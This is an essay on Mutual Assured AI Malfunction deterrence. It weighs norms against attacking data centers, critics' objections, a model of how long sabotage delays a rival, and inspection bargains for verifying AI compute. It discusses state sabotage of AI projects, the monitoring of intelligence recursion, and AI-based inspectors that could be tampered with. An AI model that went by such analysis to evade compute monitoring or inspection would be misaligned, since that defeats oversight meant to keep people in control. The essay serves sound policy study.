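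"Superintelligence Strategy" follows the part of the ABM Treaty that left cities exposed. It recommends that governments agree not to fortify large data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could persuade a rival that someone was about to make a bid for dominance. It also recommends building large AI data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. Companies are already partly doing this for commercial reasons. According to the Modern War Institute, 67% of new American facilities are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

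The absence of fallout, which leaves data centers without the protection reactors have, also makes MAIM's threat easier to believe. If Menachem Begin meant what he said about fallout over Baghdad, Israel could not have credibly threatened Osirak once the reactor was running. A government that threatens to destroy a remote data center isn't threatening an atrocity.

The absence of radiation danger also removes the kind of deadline that hurried Israel at Osirak. A data center is no more dangerous to its neighbors at full power than when it was empty, so a rival can wait for better evidence, try milder responses first and keep negotiating. This counts in MAIM's favor for anyone who dislikes it because it encourages hasty attacks.

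The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centers. When companies build an AI campus beside a nuclear plant that powers it, such an attack could release radiation, and Article 56 probably forbids it. A government that wanted to shield its most important AI project could therefore build it next to a reactor rather than far from cities.

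A blanket norm against attacking data centers would remove much of the threat that MAIM depends on. A ban on physical attacks alone would remove less of it, because espionage and cyberattacks, the methods Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, would still be available. But these methods may work partly because a more severe attack could follow. A country that knew its rival would never go beyond hacking could disconnect its machines from the internet, improve its security and carry on.

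### Retaliation and unclear triggers

Critics doubt that a government would dare to carry out the threat. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

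Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, so it needs weapons that survive a first strike and a way to identify the attacker. MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither. They add that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal.

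The reply deals with whether the saboteur must be able to retaliate. It does not answer Wildeford and Delaney's harder objection, which is that the victim might retaliate. Few deaths and no fallout would make it easier for the victim to hold back, but only once it knew what had happened. A government that detects incoming missiles can't tell whether they carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and it may have to decide how to respond within minutes, before it knows how little harm the strike will do.

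Another objection is that a rival may not know when to act. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, but an AI project can advance gradually without any one step justifying an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest acting when a rival begins an intelligence recursion, in which a large population of AI systems does AI research on its own and designs its successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this trigger comes too late. It calls the recursion about the last moment at which anyone could react, and warns that the change from ordinary software development could be small and quick. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability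 Problem* (2025) similarly argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise trigger. The United States hasn't said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Mild sabotage could show where a line is.

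That answers the demand for a precise line well, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of mistakes. Both sides can recognize an attack on a power grid, and a state can refrain from one without losing a race for a powerful technology. With AI, the deterred country would have to stop work that it considers legitimate and valuable, without knowing exactly at what point. Mazarr and two colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

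### Hiding, hardening and rebuilding

A threatened country could also make its computing harder to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground facilities and training spread over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data center takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which adds years and enormous cost, and still leaves the project vulnerable to spies and insiders. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival who fortified its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

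Mazarr recommends what they want to forbid, which is that the United States disperse, conceal, defend and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and not on a constant threat to launch one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem and better defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of AI development.

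Each camp would see the other's precaution as a threat. To Mazarr, a buried data center is like a submarine that guarantees retaliation and so calms both sides. To Hendrycks and colleagues, it is like a missile shield, which lets its owner attack without fear. The right comparison depends on what the owner could do with a finished superintelligence. Protecting the computers is defensive if the system would give its owner a modest advantage, but it is a step toward domination if the system could disarm every rival. A non-attack norm raises the same disagreement because it would protect the same machines by law.

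The last objection is that destroying data centers might not delay a determined rival for long. A rough calculation shows why. Say that a country's stock of AI computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that an attacker destroys a share $f$ of it in one day. Let $k$ be the amount that a project needs, as a multiple of the stock before the attack. If new chips keep arriving on schedule and the owner finds somewhere to run them, the project is late by

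$$D = \log_g\left(1 + \frac{f}{k}\right)$$

years. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, so take $g$ = 2, and let the attacker destroy 90% of the stock.

- A project that needs as much computing as the country had before the attack ($k$ = 1) is about 11 months late.
- A project that needs twice as much ($k$ = 2) is about six months late.
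- A project that needs four times as much ($k$ = 4) is between three and four months late.

The delay shrinks because a growing industry soon builds more than the attacker destroyed. The estimate leaves out the time to replace buildings and power equipment, so the real delay would be longer. An attacker who struck every month, or who also cut off the supply of new chips, could extend the delay to years, but that would be a war rather than a limited strike. The owner could shorten the delay by taking over computing that other companies use for ordinary services.

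MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from war games. Its author reports that in two tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and that progress slowed but never stopped. (The essay admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may be more willing to press on than real governments.)

Whether a short delay is enough depends on what the attacker wants. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so delaying the United States by six months would erase its lead, at least once. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify. They argue that it would be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, since the threat would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defenses. But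 a missile strike that gained a few months would be a poor start to negotiating that agreement.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the whole chain, taking China as the country that feels threatened:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage of some kind
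- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same estimates give about a 17% chance of serious sabotage that the United States *doesn't* accept (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, but by his estimates the dangerous outcome, which a non-attack norm is supposed to prevent, isn't much less likely than the stable one.

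### Protection in exchange for inspection

A middle option between protecting all data centers and protecting none is a bargain. A government could declare its large AI data centers and accept inspection or limits on what it does there, in exchange for a promise that nobody will attack them. Undeclared sites would get no such promise. The IAEA's safeguards are a similar arrangement. They helped Iraq win the Security Council's support after the attack on Osirak, while few governments protested the attack on Syria's secret reactor.

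This bargain combines proposals from people who otherwise disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that rivals can tell a project that threatens them from a data center that answers customers' questions, and leave the data center alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Mazarr proposes the promise not to attack, but doesn't make it depend on inspection.

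The limits come from MIRI's essay, which recommends drawing the line much earlier than a recursion, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centers, because outsiders can monitor those. This would delay some of AI's benefits. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing used to train AI models, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. The draft also provides for measures against those who break the rules. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, but a country that complied would also have less reason to fear an attack.

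The idea included force against rule-breakers from the start. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in *Time* that countries enforcing a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such an agreement would protect declared sites and leave undeclared ones under threat, so a government that wanted its AI campuses left alone would have a reason to declare them.

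MIRI's essay points out that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A rival can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it can't see them until it has inspectors. It could instead threaten more visible targets, such as data centers in general or targets unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that shared fear would lead governments to negotiate anyway, since each would rather see into the other's projects than guess. Shared fear did lead to the ABM Treaty, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could monitor each other.

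### What inspectors would have to verify

Large sites are easier to find than small ones because satellites can spot them, and Brookings calls data centers costly to conceal. But developers might learn to train models across many ordinary buildings. An agreement could require developers to gather their chips in a few declared places, which would help inspectors but make the chips easier to destroy. A country would accept that only if it believed the promise not to attack those places.

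Inspectors would then need to account for the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licenses for sales, tamper-evident cameras, checks on the scrapping of old chips, and chips that report their location by measuring signal delays. That last method is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, so it can show that a chip has left the country, but not that someone has moved it from a declared data center to an undeclared one in the next town. Cameras or visits would have to detect such moves.

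The hardest task is knowing what the chips are doing. Because that can change within minutes, monitoring would have to be continuous. Governments and companies won't show inspectors their code, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could examine the work on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. They call the idea speculative, and each country would still have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspecting system. Limits on the number of connected chips would be easier to check, but they would also restrict harmless projects.

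An agreement would also have to restrict concealment, as the ABM Treaty did. Mazarr's proposals are in tension on this point, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI and also to hide parts of its own infrastructure. If China followed the same advice, each country would know less about the other, and a promise not to attack would be harder to keep.

An undeclared data center would lose only the additional protection in the agreement. The UN Charter and the ordinary rules on civilian objects would still apply, so the loss wouldn't make the site a lawful target. This limits the harm from clerical errors, such as a company forgetting to register an expansion. A government that wanted to bomb a secret AI project would also still need a legal justification, and self-defense against what an AI system might do a year later is a weak one.

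The most dangerous site might well be a declared one. A country could build an enormous campus under inspection, use it lawfully for years, then expel the inspectors and start the forbidden training run on the same machines. An agreement would have to end protection when the inspectors leave, and rivals would need enough time to act before the run finished. If a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, they might have enough time. If it takes weeks or days, as some of their critics think possible, protection would end too late for rivals to stop the run. Limits on the size of declared campuses would give rivals more time, which is an argument for combining inspection with a cap on computing.

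Unlike a promise between two rivals, an inspection agreement would give other countries a reason to object to an attack. As with Osirak, bombing a site that inspectors had cleared would discredit the inspections, even without fallout. This reason would apply only to inspected sites, probably the large AI campuses. The ordinary cloud sites that armies bombed in 2026 would not be covered unless their owners wanted to join the agreement and their military customers moved out.
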